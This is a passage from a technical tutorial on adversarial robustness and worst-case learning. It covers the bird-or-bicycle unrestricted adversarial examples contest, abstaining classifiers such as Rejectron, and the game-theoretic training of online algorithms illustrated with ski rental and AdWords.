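If an adversary may submit any picture, the label can't be taken from an original image or a proof, and many pictures have no correct label. Without the perturbation bound ε, the rules must therefore say which images count and who decides what they show. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which human judges settle both questions.

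### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In the contest, a classifier must tell birds from bicycles. Brown and colleagues chose this task because people find it easy and modern classifiers can label every ordinary test image correctly. Attackers may use any method to produce a picture of a bird that the classifier labels a bicycle, or the reverse. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, suggest taking new photographs, rendering 3D models or using a generative model.

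At least three judges look at each image. It counts as a bird only if all of them are sure that it shows a bird and no bicycle, not even a toy or a drawing of one. The bird must also be whole, unobstructed and real (or a photorealistic rendering), and fill at least half of the image. These rules exclude random noise and birds riding bicycles, so a classifier can't lose on a picture with no clear answer.

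One set, containing every image the judges agree on, replaces the separate perturbation sets S(x). No formula describes this set, so an attack can't project an image back into it the way PGD projects into S(x). Asking three people about every candidate image would also be far too slow for training, where PGD may alter each image seven times in every pass through the data. The contest therefore tests classifiers, and defenders can train them however they like.

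A defending classifier may answer "bird", answer "bicycle" or abstain, which makes it a selective classifier. A single wrong answer on a valid image breaks it, but abstaining doesn't. To qualify, it must answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images without a mistake, so it can't abstain on everything. Attackers get its code and weights. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days wins half of the prize pool, and the other half goes to attackers. A winner might still make confident mistakes that nobody had found, but people with full access and a financial motive would have looked for them.

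Fazlija and colleagues (2025) have since used human judges on a larger scale. In *SCOOTER*, they collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people to test whether images from six unrestricted attacks looked unaltered. All six attacks failed. That wouldn't disqualify their images from a contest like this one, which allows any image that is plainly a bird, however odd it looks. The language model GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images from four of the attacks, so it could screen some images before people judge the rest.

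### The warm-up

Before offering prizes, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The first made small ℓ∞ changes using SPSA, the gradient-free method Uesato and colleagues had used to break other defences. The second, the boundary attack, made small ℓ2 changes using only the classifier's predicted labels. The third tried a grid of rotations and shifts. The table shows accuracy when each classifier labels 80% of the images and abstains on the rest.

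| Classifier | Clean | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary network, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two used forms of adversarial training. TRADESv2 adapts TRADES, the method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), to handle rotations and shifts as well as small pixel changes.

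A perfect score proves little here, because defenders knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues show this with a few lines of code that add random noise to the image and round the classifier's output to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary that the boundary attack tries to follow, and the rounding leaves no slope for SPSA to estimate. Both attacks fail completely, although the classifier is no better at recognising birds.

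The main contest appears never to have opened. After the perfect entry, the organisers announced that they were verifying it and preparing to launch, and their notice still describes the warm-up as under way. The *unrestricted adversarial examples* listing on Good First Issue, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to the contest's code to 17 September 2020. So nobody knows whether either leading entry would have survived 90 days of unrestricted attacks.

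### Two things a learner needs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that holds for any test inputs the adversary chooses. The learner receives labelled training examples from a distribution P. It then sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer, and it may abstain on the rest. A simple problem shows why the learner needs both the option to abstain and access to the unlabelled test inputs.

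Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 100, and the right answer is "positive" inside some unknown interval and "negative" outside it. The positive training examples run from 40 to 60, and the nearest negative ones are at 30 and 70. The interval must begin somewhere between 30 and 40, but the data don't show where. Whichever answer the learner gives at 35 is wrong for some interval that fits the data, and an adversary who knows the true interval can submit 35 every time. A learner that must always answer can therefore be wrong on every test input. If it may abstain, it can reject inputs between 30 and 40 and between 60 and 70, and make no errors.

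Abstaining isn't enough when the interval is tiny. Suppose P spreads inputs evenly from 0 to 100, and the true interval is only 0.001 long. With 1,000 training examples, there is a 99% chance that none falls inside the interval and all are negative. The interval could then be in almost any gap between them. If the learner rejects every place where it could be, it rejects practically all ordinary inputs. If it answers "negative" in most places, the adversary can submit 1,000 inputs from inside the interval, and the learner will probably get them all wrong.

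Seeing the test inputs solves this, because the learner can detect when 1,000 inputs are crowded into one gap. It can reject every input in any gap that contains more than 10 test inputs and answer "negative" everywhere else. The true interval contains no training example, so it fits inside a single gap, and the learner makes at most 10 errors out of 1,000 wherever the adversary puts the inputs. If nobody tampers with the test, this rule rejects only about 6 of the 1,000 inputs on average.

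The same attack works on any imperfect classifier that evaluates each input separately. An adversary who finds one input it misclassifies can submit that input repeatedly.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes of classifier. It works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h to the training examples.
2. Among all classifiers in the class that agree with h on every training example, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
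3. If those inputs make up more than a share ε of the whole test set, reject every input on which c and h disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and give h's answer on every input not rejected.

Here ε is a tolerance for errors, not a distance. In the example with the tiny interval, if h answers "negative" everywhere and ε is 1%, each c is an interval that fits between two training examples and covers more than 10 test inputs.

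An ordinary training program can carry out step 2 on an artificial dataset. With n training examples and n test inputs, the dataset contains each training example n + 1 times with h's label, and each remaining test input once with the opposite of h's label. A classifier that disagrees with h on even one training example makes n + 1 errors there, more than it could avoid on all the test inputs together. The classifier with the fewest errors is therefore the c that step 2 requires. The procedure returns to step 2 only after rejecting more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so it returns fewer than 1/ε times.

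The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule and holds for every possible test set. The true rule f belongs to the class and agrees with h on every training example, so it is always a candidate for c. If the accepted inputs that h gets wrong made up more than a fraction ε of the test set, f would disagree with h on all of them, and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped.

Rejections are limited because Rejectron never rejects a training example, and unaltered test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. If the class isn't too rich, a region that contains none of the training examples is unlikely to contain many fresh ones. The VC dimension d measures this richness as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, since no interval can include two outer points and leave out the one between them.

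To state the guarantee, suppose that nature draws n original test inputs from P, and the adversary then replaces as many of them as it likes. It may know the training data, h and the algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs answered wrongly and the share of original inputs that fall in the rejected region are both at most

√( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

when ε is set to this value. For intervals, with δ = 1%, the limit is 7.6% for n = 10,000 and 0.9% for n = 1,000,000. It shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), whereas the error in ordinary learning shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes make this slower rate unavoidable.

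The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the true rule belongs to the class and does not change between training and testing. If even the best classifier in the class errs on up to 1% of inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below about 3.5%. The class must also be simple compared with the amount of data. For n = 10,000, the limit exceeds 100% once d passes about 350, and d is far larger for large neural networks.

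The theorem also doesn't limit how many adversarial inputs the learner rejects. If the adversary replaces 30% of the test inputs, the learner may reject that entire 30%. The learner can't reject many inputs of a kind that is common in the training distribution, but an adversary can easily avoid those. Any useful limit on total rejections has to allow for the share of inputs that the adversary replaced.

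As a proof of concept, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters. Their adversary found one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it by slightly changing one pixel in each. SelectiveNet, an existing selective classifier that processes each image separately, had a reported error rate of 76.78% in this test. A much simplified relative of Rejectron trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, then rejected those that clearly came from the test. It achieved low error while rejecting few ordinary letters. But thousands of near-copies are unusually easy to spot, so the result is weak evidence about an adversary who submits varied images.

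### Whether abstaining evades the task

A classifier that abstains on every adversarial image hasn't learned to recognise any of them. Abstaining can also do harm. If people must review each rejected image, a spammer can overwhelm them by sending more. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejections may fall unevenly on groups that are rare in the training data, and advise collecting more diverse data in that case. Some systems, such as an algorithm that allocates advertisements, can't abstain at all.

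Brown and colleagues reply that the dangerous outcome is a confident mistake. A home assistant can ask the user when it is uncertain who should receive a private message, but if it is confidently wrong, it sends the message to a stranger. The 80% rule also ensures that the classifier remains useful on ordinary images. This reply is convincing when it is practical for someone to handle the rejected cases.

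Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, make that cost explicit. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs a fixed amount α. Their learner considers every rule in the class that fits the training data, and chooses where to abstain so that its cost is as low as possible under the worst of those rules. This is robust optimisation again, but the uncertainty is about the true rule, since the learner can already see the test inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost is at most

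α × (share of inputs altered) + (2d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n

For intervals with n = 10,000, δ = 1%, α = 0.1 and 30% of inputs altered, Kalai and Kanade's limit on the loss is 3.6%, while the limits for Rejectron guarantee only about 11%. If abstaining were penalized as heavily as an error (α = 1), Kalai and Kanade's limit would be above 30%, which is hardly better than answering everything and getting every altered input wrong. Whether abstaining helps therefore depends mainly on α.

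For small perturbations, abstaining isn't much easier than classifying correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows how to turn a classifier that rejects or correctly classifies every image altered by up to ε into one that correctly classifies every image altered by up to ε/2. Given an altered image, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for any image that the old one accepts, and copies the answer. The search succeeds because the original image is in range and the old classifier accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, so the accepted answer must be right.

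This search would take far too long in practice, but it helps check claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, which makes those claims doubtful. The argument doesn't apply directly to Rejectron, which allows some errors and selects inputs to reject only after processing the whole batch.

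### Later results

Rejectron needs a program that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, a problem that is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that accepting or rejecting the test set as a whole is no easier than rejecting individual inputs if the training distribution can be anything, because an efficient method for the first task can be turned into one for the second. Both tasks are therefore probably intractable even for linear classifiers. An efficient algorithm for linear classifiers becomes possible if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

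Another approach is to assume that the training distribution has a convenient form, while still allowing arbitrary test inputs. The method in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly searches for a region that contains a much larger share of the test inputs than of the training examples, and rejects the test inputs in it. It is much faster than earlier methods for several classes of functions, including logical formulas when the training inputs are uniformly random bit strings.

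Rejectron also has to wait for a whole batch, so it suits a company that checks uploaded images once a day but not a system that must respond immediately. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies inputs that arrive one at a time, some from a fixed distribution and others from an adversary. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input came from the fixed distribution. The labels give the learner information about the adversary's inputs, as the batch did for Rejectron. If the adversary repeats an input that fooled the learner, the learner has already seen its correct label.

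*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in this setting, a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can learn intervals with at most 96 mistakes in a million rounds and, on average, at most two abstentions on ordinary inputs. This holds even if the adversary adapts to the learner's answers.

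Not knowing the distribution makes the problem much harder. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that even for some classes with a VC dimension of 1, the total number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions must grow at least as fast as √T, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,000 in a million rounds. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, with a total that grows roughly like T^(3/4), or about 30,000 in a million rounds. Blanchard and colleagues reduced the total to √T, matching the lower bound, for adversaries that fix their inputs in advance. For adversaries that adapt, they come close to √T only for some classes, including linear classifiers.

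## Why learning a worst-case algorithm removes the bound

An algorithm for AdWords can't abstain, but a computer can calculate the best possible revenue for any list of bids. An adversary can therefore change an instance freely without making the score unreliable. Zuzic and colleagues argue that the adversary needs this freedom if training is to produce an algorithm with a worst-case guarantee.

### From a guarantee to a generator

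Written out in full, their argument has four steps:

1. A worst-case guarantee, such as a competitive ratio, covers every valid instance, however unusual.
2. The perturbation set S(x) must therefore contain every valid instance, whatever x is. Training takes no account of an instance outside the set, so the algorithm may do badly on it.
3. The adversary then has the same problem to solve at every training example, with the same worst result. The average over the training data becomes an average of identical numbers, and the examples no longer affect the outcome.
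4. An adversary that gets nothing from the example doesn't need one. It can build instances from nothing, which makes it a generator.

In symbols, let x₁, …, xₙ be the training instances, and let L(θ, I) be the loss on instance I of the algorithm with parameters θ. There is no separate label y, because I determines its own best result. Bounded adversarial training minimises

( max over I in S(x₁) of L(θ, I) + … + max over I in S(xₙ) of L(θ, I) ) / n

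Now let every S(xᵢ) be the set X of all valid instances. Each of the n maxima is then the same number, M(θ), and their average is n × M(θ) / n = M(θ). The trainer's problem becomes

min over θ of [ max over I in X of L(θ, I) ]

which doesn't mention the training instances at all. When the algorithm pays costs, L can be the ratio of its cost to the lowest possible cost, so lower is better. For AdWords, where a higher ratio is better, the trainer looks for the algorithm A whose lowest V(A, I) is as high as possible.

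### A short ski season

The ski rental problem shows what a bound can leave out. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. A skier who knew would buy at once if the season were longer than 10 days and rent if it were shorter, so the lowest possible cost of a k-day season is the smaller of k and 10. A skier who plans to buy on day b pays k if the season ends before day b, and b + 9 otherwise.

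Suppose every season in the training data lasts 30 days, and the adversary may change the length by up to 5 days. Buying on day one costs 10, which is the lowest possible cost for every season from 25 to 35 days. Under bounded training, this rule would have a worst-case ratio of 1. But in a one-day season the rule costs 10 and renting costs 1, so the ratio is 10.

The table shows how the worst ratio (lower is better) depends on the limit, for this rule and for one that rents for nine days and buys on day 10.

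| Largest change | Season lengths | Buy on day 1 | Buy on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 25–35 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 20 days | 10–50 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 24 days | 6–54 | 1.67 | 1.9 |
| 25 days | 5–55 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 29 days | 1–59 | 10 | 1.9 |

With any limit up to 24 days, the best fixed rule is to buy on day one. At 25 days the best rule switches to buying on day 10, and wider limits don't change it, because that rule never costs more than 1.9 times the optimum. (Randomised rules can do better.) A limit of 25 would therefore have been enough, but to choose it the trainer would have to know in advance which short seasons matter, which is what the adversary is meant to find.

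Something similar happened with real data. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for admitting requests to a fixed-capacity batch on graphics processors. Rules trained for average performance turned away small requests to save capacity for larger ones. This worked on long streams, but short streams ended before the larger requests arrived, which left capacity unused.

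### Why more examples are not enough

The second step of the argument has a gap, because small sets around many examples could together cover every instance without any single S(x) containing them all. For realistic problems, though, this would take too many examples. Zuzic and colleagues trained on instances with 25 ads and 5 advertisers, so each instance has 125 bids, each between 0 and 1. If the adversary can change each bid by up to 0.1, it takes five examples to cover the range of one bid, and 5¹²⁵, or about 10⁸⁷, to cover every combination.

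Even full coverage wouldn't give a guarantee, because the trainer would still average the worst ratios across the recorded seasons. Suppose 99 recorded seasons last 30 days and one lasts a single day, with changes of up to 5 days allowed. Buying on day one has a worst ratio of 1 around each long season and 10 around the short one, for an average of 1.09. Buying on day 10 averages 1.89. Bounded training would therefore still favor buying on day one, even though the adversary has found the one-day season.

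Karimi and colleagues saw this effect in their experiment. On 7.5% of streams, the rules trained for average performance did worse than admitting requests in order of arrival. This share rose to 10.4% when a search added difficult streams to the training data but the score remained an average. It fell below 0.01% when the score was the average over the 5% of streams where the new rule compared worst with the old one. That score keeps good results on easy streams from outweighing bad ones on hard streams, though it isn't quite a worst case.

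### Free within a stated domain

The adversary is "unbounded" only in the sense that it can choose any instance within a stated domain. In most of Zuzic and colleagues' experiments, it must produce exactly 25 ads and 5 advertisers, with bids between 0 and 1 and a budget of 5 for each advertiser. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Du, Huang and Wu, 2021), the adversary decides how much each arriving customer is willing to pay, but it chooses from a known, finite set of amounts. Unlike a perturbation bound, such a domain doesn't depend on the training data, so a user can check whether an instance belongs to it without knowing what the algorithm was trained on.

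Some limit on the instances is often unavoidable. A skier who always rents pays k/10 times the optimum in a long season of k days, so this rule has no worst instance unless the season length is capped. The choice of allowed instances also affects how good an algorithm can be. For AdWords, the upper limit on what a fixed rule can guarantee rises from 1/2 to about 0.63 when bids are very small.

The guarantee holds only within the domain, and performance outside it may be much worse. Karimi and colleagues also trained rules on the worst instances they could find among small ones, where computing the optimum is practical. On one packing problem, these rules did worse than the existing method on 11% of larger instances, compared with 0.08% for rules trained on the worst 5% of larger instances.

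### Comparing with the best possible result

Shaham and colleagues bound the perturbation because no decision can withstand arbitrary changes. The same reasoning would apply to AdWords if the payoff were raw revenue. The adversary could set every bid close to zero, so every algorithm would earn almost nothing and the trainer would have nothing to improve. Dividing by the best possible revenue for the instance removes this problem, because an algorithm that earns that revenue has a ratio of 1, however small the bids are. The adversary then gains only from instances on which the algorithm could have done better.

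*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) describes the same difficulty with agents that learn to navigate mazes. An adversary rewarded for the agent's failures tends to wall off the goal. The paper's solution adds a second agent and rewards the adversary by the difference between the two agents' scores. Both agents fail in an impossible maze, so the adversary gets no reward for building one.

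Dennis and colleagues trace the first kind of payoff to Wald and the second to Leonard Savage's minimax regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result. They prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimising the worst regret finds a policy that also succeeds wherever possible. The proof requires the gap in payoff between success and failure to be larger than the differences in payoff among successes or among failures.

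Du and colleagues also use the difference from the optimum, because it makes the training updates easier to derive. Zuzic and colleagues use the ratio. The choice matters in ski rental. The table compares four rules over seasons of every length, and lower values are better in every column.

| Rule | Worst cost | Worst difference from optimum | Worst ratio to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on day 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
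| Buy on day 5 | 14 | 9 | 2.8 |
| Buy on day 10 | 19 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Buy on day 11 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

Raw cost favours buying on day one, which has by far the worst ratio. The difference can't rank the rules that buy in the first ten days, because each wastes 9 in its worst case and the difference ignores how long the season was. Only the ratio favours waiting until day 10. A skier who cares about the total amount wasted might reasonably prefer the difference, but achieving a good competitive ratio calls for training on the ratio.

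Either comparison requires the best possible result for whatever instance the adversary builds. In ski rental this takes one line of arithmetic, and for AdWords a standard solver computes it. These problems are hard because the algorithm can't see the future, so they are much easier once the whole instance is known. Many other problems remain NP-hard even then. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact solver for bin packing where it can prove its answer optimal, and otherwise a lower limit on the number of bins. If that limit is too low, the algorithm looks worse than it is, and the adversary may earn a reward for an instance the algorithm handled well.

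Karimi and colleagues avoid computing the optimum by comparing each new rule with an existing one on the same instance. They prove that if the new rule performs better on average even over the worst 5% of these comparisons, then its largest 5% of gaps to the optimum are also smaller on average than the old rule's. However, this method treats an instance as harmless if both rules do equally badly on it.

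### The cost of caution

A worst-case algorithm can be needlessly cautious. If seasons last about 30 days every year, a skier who buys on day 10 pays 19 each time instead of 10. For AdWords, the best worst-case algorithm is MSVV. It multiplies each bid by 1 − e^(−s), where s is the share of the advertiser's budget still unspent, and gives the ad to the advertiser with the highest result. Suppose A bids 1 with half its budget left, and B bids 0.7 with its whole budget left. The results are 0.39 and 0.44, so B gets the ad. If A's budget would have lasted anyway, the search engine has given up 0.3 in revenue without any benefit.

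Roughgarden gives a well-known case where worst-case analysis leads to the wrong choice of algorithm. The simplex method for linear programming is very fast in practice, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed instances on which it takes exponential time. The ellipsoid method has a much better worst case but isn't competitive with simplex in practice. Roughgarden finds it "rather paranoid" to assume, outside security, that someone chooses the instance to defeat the algorithm. Zuzic and colleagues reply that advertisers study a search engine's algorithm and adapt their bids to it, and that a viral event can suddenly change what people search for. This is a good reason to protect against unusual bids, though it doesn't show that anyone will ever send the worst possible ones.

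Training on the worst cases can lower or raise average performance, depending on the task. In the experiment with graphics processors, training on the worst 5% of comparisons cut the average improvement over the existing rule from 29.8% to 12.3%. But on two other tasks, packing virtual machines onto servers and choosing server locations, the rules trained this way were also better on average.

Where there is a conflict, Zuzic and colleagues mix the two kinds of training. With probability α, a training step uses typical instances and their average ratio, and otherwise it uses a hard instance from the adversary. The trainer thus optimises approximately

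α × (average ratio on typical instances) + (1 − α) × (worst ratio)

The training data matter again, but only in the first term. In ski rental, with typical seasons of 30 days and α = 0.9, the best fixed rule is to buy on day 3. It costs 1.2 times the optimum in a typical season and 4 times at worst, compared with 1 and 10 for buying on day 1. The skier pays 12 in a typical season instead of 19, but the worst-case ratio rises from its best value of 1.9 to 4.

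*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2018) reaches the same compromise with a forecast of the season's length. Its rule has a setting λ between 0 and 1. The rule costs at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum however wrong the forecast is. With λ = 0.3 and a forecast of 30 days, the rule buys on day 3. Unlike mixed training, this method has a proof for both cases, but someone had to design the rule by hand.

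Another option is to keep a bound. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for packing items into bins as they arrive, while an adversary searched for hard instances close to five training instances. They note that as the allowed distance grows without limit, the set comes to include every feasible instance, and they deliberately keep the distance small. On item sizes unlike those in training, the rules used 1.95% more bins than a lower limit on the number needed, compared with 3.60% without an adversary. Skipping the step that pulls instances back to the edge of the allowed set raised the figure to 5.96%, which they attribute to training on extreme cases and neglecting typical ones. However, removing only the check on distance gave 2.01%, so the evidence for the bound is mixed. The tests used ordinary distributions of item sizes, so they don't measure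 how the rules perform in the worst case.

Typical instances can also stabilise training. Ke and colleagues always include a small share of them, partly to keep the algorithm from specialising too early in the first instances the adversary produces.

### Searching without a starting point

Without a training example to start from, the adversary's search is harder. An ordinary photograph nearly always has adversarial examples close to it, and the gradient of the loss at the photograph leads towards them. An adversary searching a whole domain has to choose where to start, and at many starting points the gradient doesn't help.

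Ski rental shows how a gradient search can miss the worst case. If the current rule is to buy on day one, the ratio is 1 for every season of 10 days or more, so a search that starts at 30 days stays there because small changes in length don't change the ratio. A search that starts at 8 days moves down to one day, because the ratio rises as the season gets shorter. If seasons can last up to 60 days, a random start falls below 10 days only 15% of the time, and ten random starts would all miss that range about 20% of the time.

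With 125 bids, good starting points may be far rarer. Zuzic and colleagues report that random bids make easy instances, on which even simple algorithms do well. In the hard instances, many advertisers bid high for the early ads and few do so for the later ones. Creating that pattern takes coordinated changes to many bids, so their adversary is a neural network that turns random noise into a complete table of bids. Training still follows a gradient, but it adjusts the network's weights instead of a single table, and it regularly restarts the network with new random weights.

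Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Being Difficult*, compared two ways of building bad instances from scratch. One made random changes to the numbers in a random instance and kept improvements. The other had a language model repeatedly rewrite a short program that prints an instance. They tested both on a method for the knapsack problem that considers items one at a time and keeps a list of the best trade-offs between weight and profit. The goal was to make an intermediate list much longer than the final one, so that the method wastes effort. Random changes produced an intermediate list 1.93 times as long as the final one, and the programs produced one 646.92 times as long.

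The difference was much smaller for a common bin-packing rule, which used 1.478 times as many bins as necessary on instances made by random changes and 1.497 times as many on instances made by the programs. The knapsack comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of programs, because the random search was limited to three minutes and 20 items.

The bin-packing instances suggest that programs can help because they easily repeat a size exactly, whereas small random changes almost never make two sizes equal. The random search ended with 13 items of 13 different sizes, while the program's instance had 14 items of only four sizes. Nikoleit and colleagues could simplify that pattern by hand to two sizes and extend it to larger instances, whose ratio approaches 1.5.

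## The game between algorithm and adversary

An algorithm that makes random choices is harder to exploit than a fixed rule. Zuzic and colleagues base their training method on game theory, which explains how much this randomness can help.

Algorithm design can be treated as a zero-sum game between an algorithm player and an adversary, like the one between Wald's statistician and Nature. The payoff table has a row for every deterministic algorithm A and a column for every instance I. The algorithm player picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and the payoff is the ratio V(A, I) in that cell. The algorithm player wants a high ratio for AdWords and a low one for ski rental.

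### Ski rental with a price of 2

Suppose renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 2. A skier who knew the length of the season would pay 1 for a one-day season and 2 for any longer one. Buying on day one always costs 2. Buying on day two costs 1 if the season ends after one day and 3 otherwise. The table gives the ratio of each strategy's cost to what the skier who knew the season's length would pay (lower is better).

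| Rule | One-day season | Two or more days | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on day 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Buy on day 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Buy on day 1 with probability 1/3, otherwise on day 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The best fixed rule is to buy on day two, which guarantees a ratio of 3/2. Rules that wait longer have a ratio of at least 2 in a long season.

A skier who chooses between the first two rules at random can do better. If p is the probability of buying on day one, the expected ratio is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p in a one-day season and p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 0.5p in a longer one. Both ratios equal 4/3 at p = 1/3, and any other p raises one of them above 4/3.

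A single row or column is a pure strategy, and a probability distribution over rows or columns is a mixed strategy, so a mixed strategy for the algorithm player is a randomised algorithm. Randomising helps only if the adversary has to choose the season before learning the result of the draw, though the adversary may know the probabilities. An adversary who also knew the result would choose a one-day season whenever the skier was about to buy on day one, and a long season otherwise. The average ratio would then be 2 × 1/3 + 1.5 × 2/3 = 5/3, which is worse than the ratio of the best fixed rule.

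With the earlier price of 10, randomising lowers the guaranteed ratio from 1.9 to about 1.54. The skier buys on a randomly chosen day among the first ten, with a probability that rises from 6% on day one to 15% on day ten. As the price grows, the best fixed ratio approaches 2 and the best randomised ratio approaches e/(e − 1), about 1.582. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) credits these results to Karlin and colleagues, in 1988 and 1994.

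### Von Neumann's theorem and Yao's principle

With pure strategies, the order of moves matters. The adversary can force a ratio of 3/2 if the skier commits to a rule first, but the skier can always achieve 1 if the adversary commits to a season first. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this difference disappears in a finite game once both players may use mixed strategies.

In this example, the adversary can commit to a one-day season with probability 1/3 and a four-day season with probability 2/3. Buying on day one then has an average ratio of 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 4/3, and buying on day two has an average of 1 × 1/3 + 1.5 × 2/3 = 4/3. Waiting longer averages at least 5/3. So no rule can beat 4/3 against this adversary, even if the skier knows the probabilities, and the randomised rule in the table guarantees 4/3 against any adversary. This number is the value of the game. (A two-day season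 wouldn't serve as the long one, because a skier who always rented would then pay the lowest possible cost every time.)

Applied to algorithms, the theorem goes by the name of Yao's principle, after a 1977 paper by Andrew Yao. For costs, it says that

min over randomised algorithms of [ max over instances of the expected ratio ] = max over distributions of instances of [ min over deterministic algorithms of the expected ratio ]

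For revenue, min and max change places.

Researchers mostly use one direction of this equation. *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* (2026) states it as a lemma: if some distribution over instances gives every deterministic algorithm an expected ratio of at least ρ, then no randomised algorithm has a competitive ratio below ρ. A randomised algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it also averages at least ρ under that distribution, and its ratio must therefore be at least ρ on some instance. According to *Online Algorithms via Minimax and Posterior Matching* (Kesselheim, Molinaro et al., 2026), Borodin, Linial and Saks introduced this method for online algorithms in 1987, and it is now the standard way to prove limits on how well any online algorithm can do.

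### Why the hardest distribution is not enough

Even when theory supplies the hardest distribution, skipping the game and training only on instances drawn from that distribution may not produce the best randomised algorithm. That algorithm scores as well as possible on the distribution, but much worse algorithms can score equally well.

Buying on day one, buying on day two and every mixture of the two have an average ratio of 4/3 against the one-day and four-day seasons above, so the training loss is the same for all of them. Training therefore gives no signal to change a learner that starts by always buying on day one, although its worst ratio is 2. Drawing more seasons from the same distribution wouldn't help.

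Adjusting the distribution wouldn't help either. If one-day seasons become slightly more common, the best response is to buy on day two every time, and if they become slightly less common, it is to buy on day one every time. No distribution makes the one-third mixture the only best response, because the mixture's average result is a weighted average of its two rules' results and can't be better than both.

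Zuzic and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, always playing rock does as well as anything else, but it loses every round to an opponent who switches to paper. They say AdWords has the same problem. In 2018, Kong, Liaw and colleagues had trained AdWords networks on distributions that theorists knew to be hard, combining several kinds to keep the network from settling on a weak rule. Choosing those distributions took expert knowledge, so Zuzic and colleagues argue that a trainer without it has to solve for both players.

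### No-regret play

If the players take turns making their best response, they may never settle on a strategy for either side. Suppose the skier starts by buying on day one. The adversary replies with a one-day season, the skier switches to buying on day two, the adversary replies with a long season, and the skier switches back, so the cycle repeats forever. Averaging the skier's choices, with each rule used half the time, still gives a worst ratio of 1.5, no better than the best fixed rule.

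The skier overreacts to the latest season. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, give a method that takes account of every earlier round:

1. Give each row a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play the mixed strategy in which each row's probability is proportional to its weight.
3. Let the adversary see these probabilities and choose an instance.
4. Multiply each row's weight by β^loss, where β is a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is that row's result on the instance, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
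5. Return to step 2.

For ski rental, the loss can be the ratio minus 1. With β = 0.9, the skier starts with p = 1/2, and the worst season for that strategy lasts one day. After seven such seasons, p has fallen to 0.32 and a long season becomes the worst one. From then on, p cycles through 0.32, 0.34 and 0.31, while the adversary sends two long seasons for every one-day season. The skier's average strategy is close to the best mixture, and the adversary's choices reproduce the hardest distribution, although the players were given neither in advance.

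The method keeps the player's regret low. Here regret means the player's average loss minus the average loss of the best single row on the same sequence of instances. (In Savage's minimax regret, the comparison is with the best result on each separate instance.) For n rows, T rounds and a suitable β, Freund and Schapire prove that the regret is at most

Δ = √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n) / T

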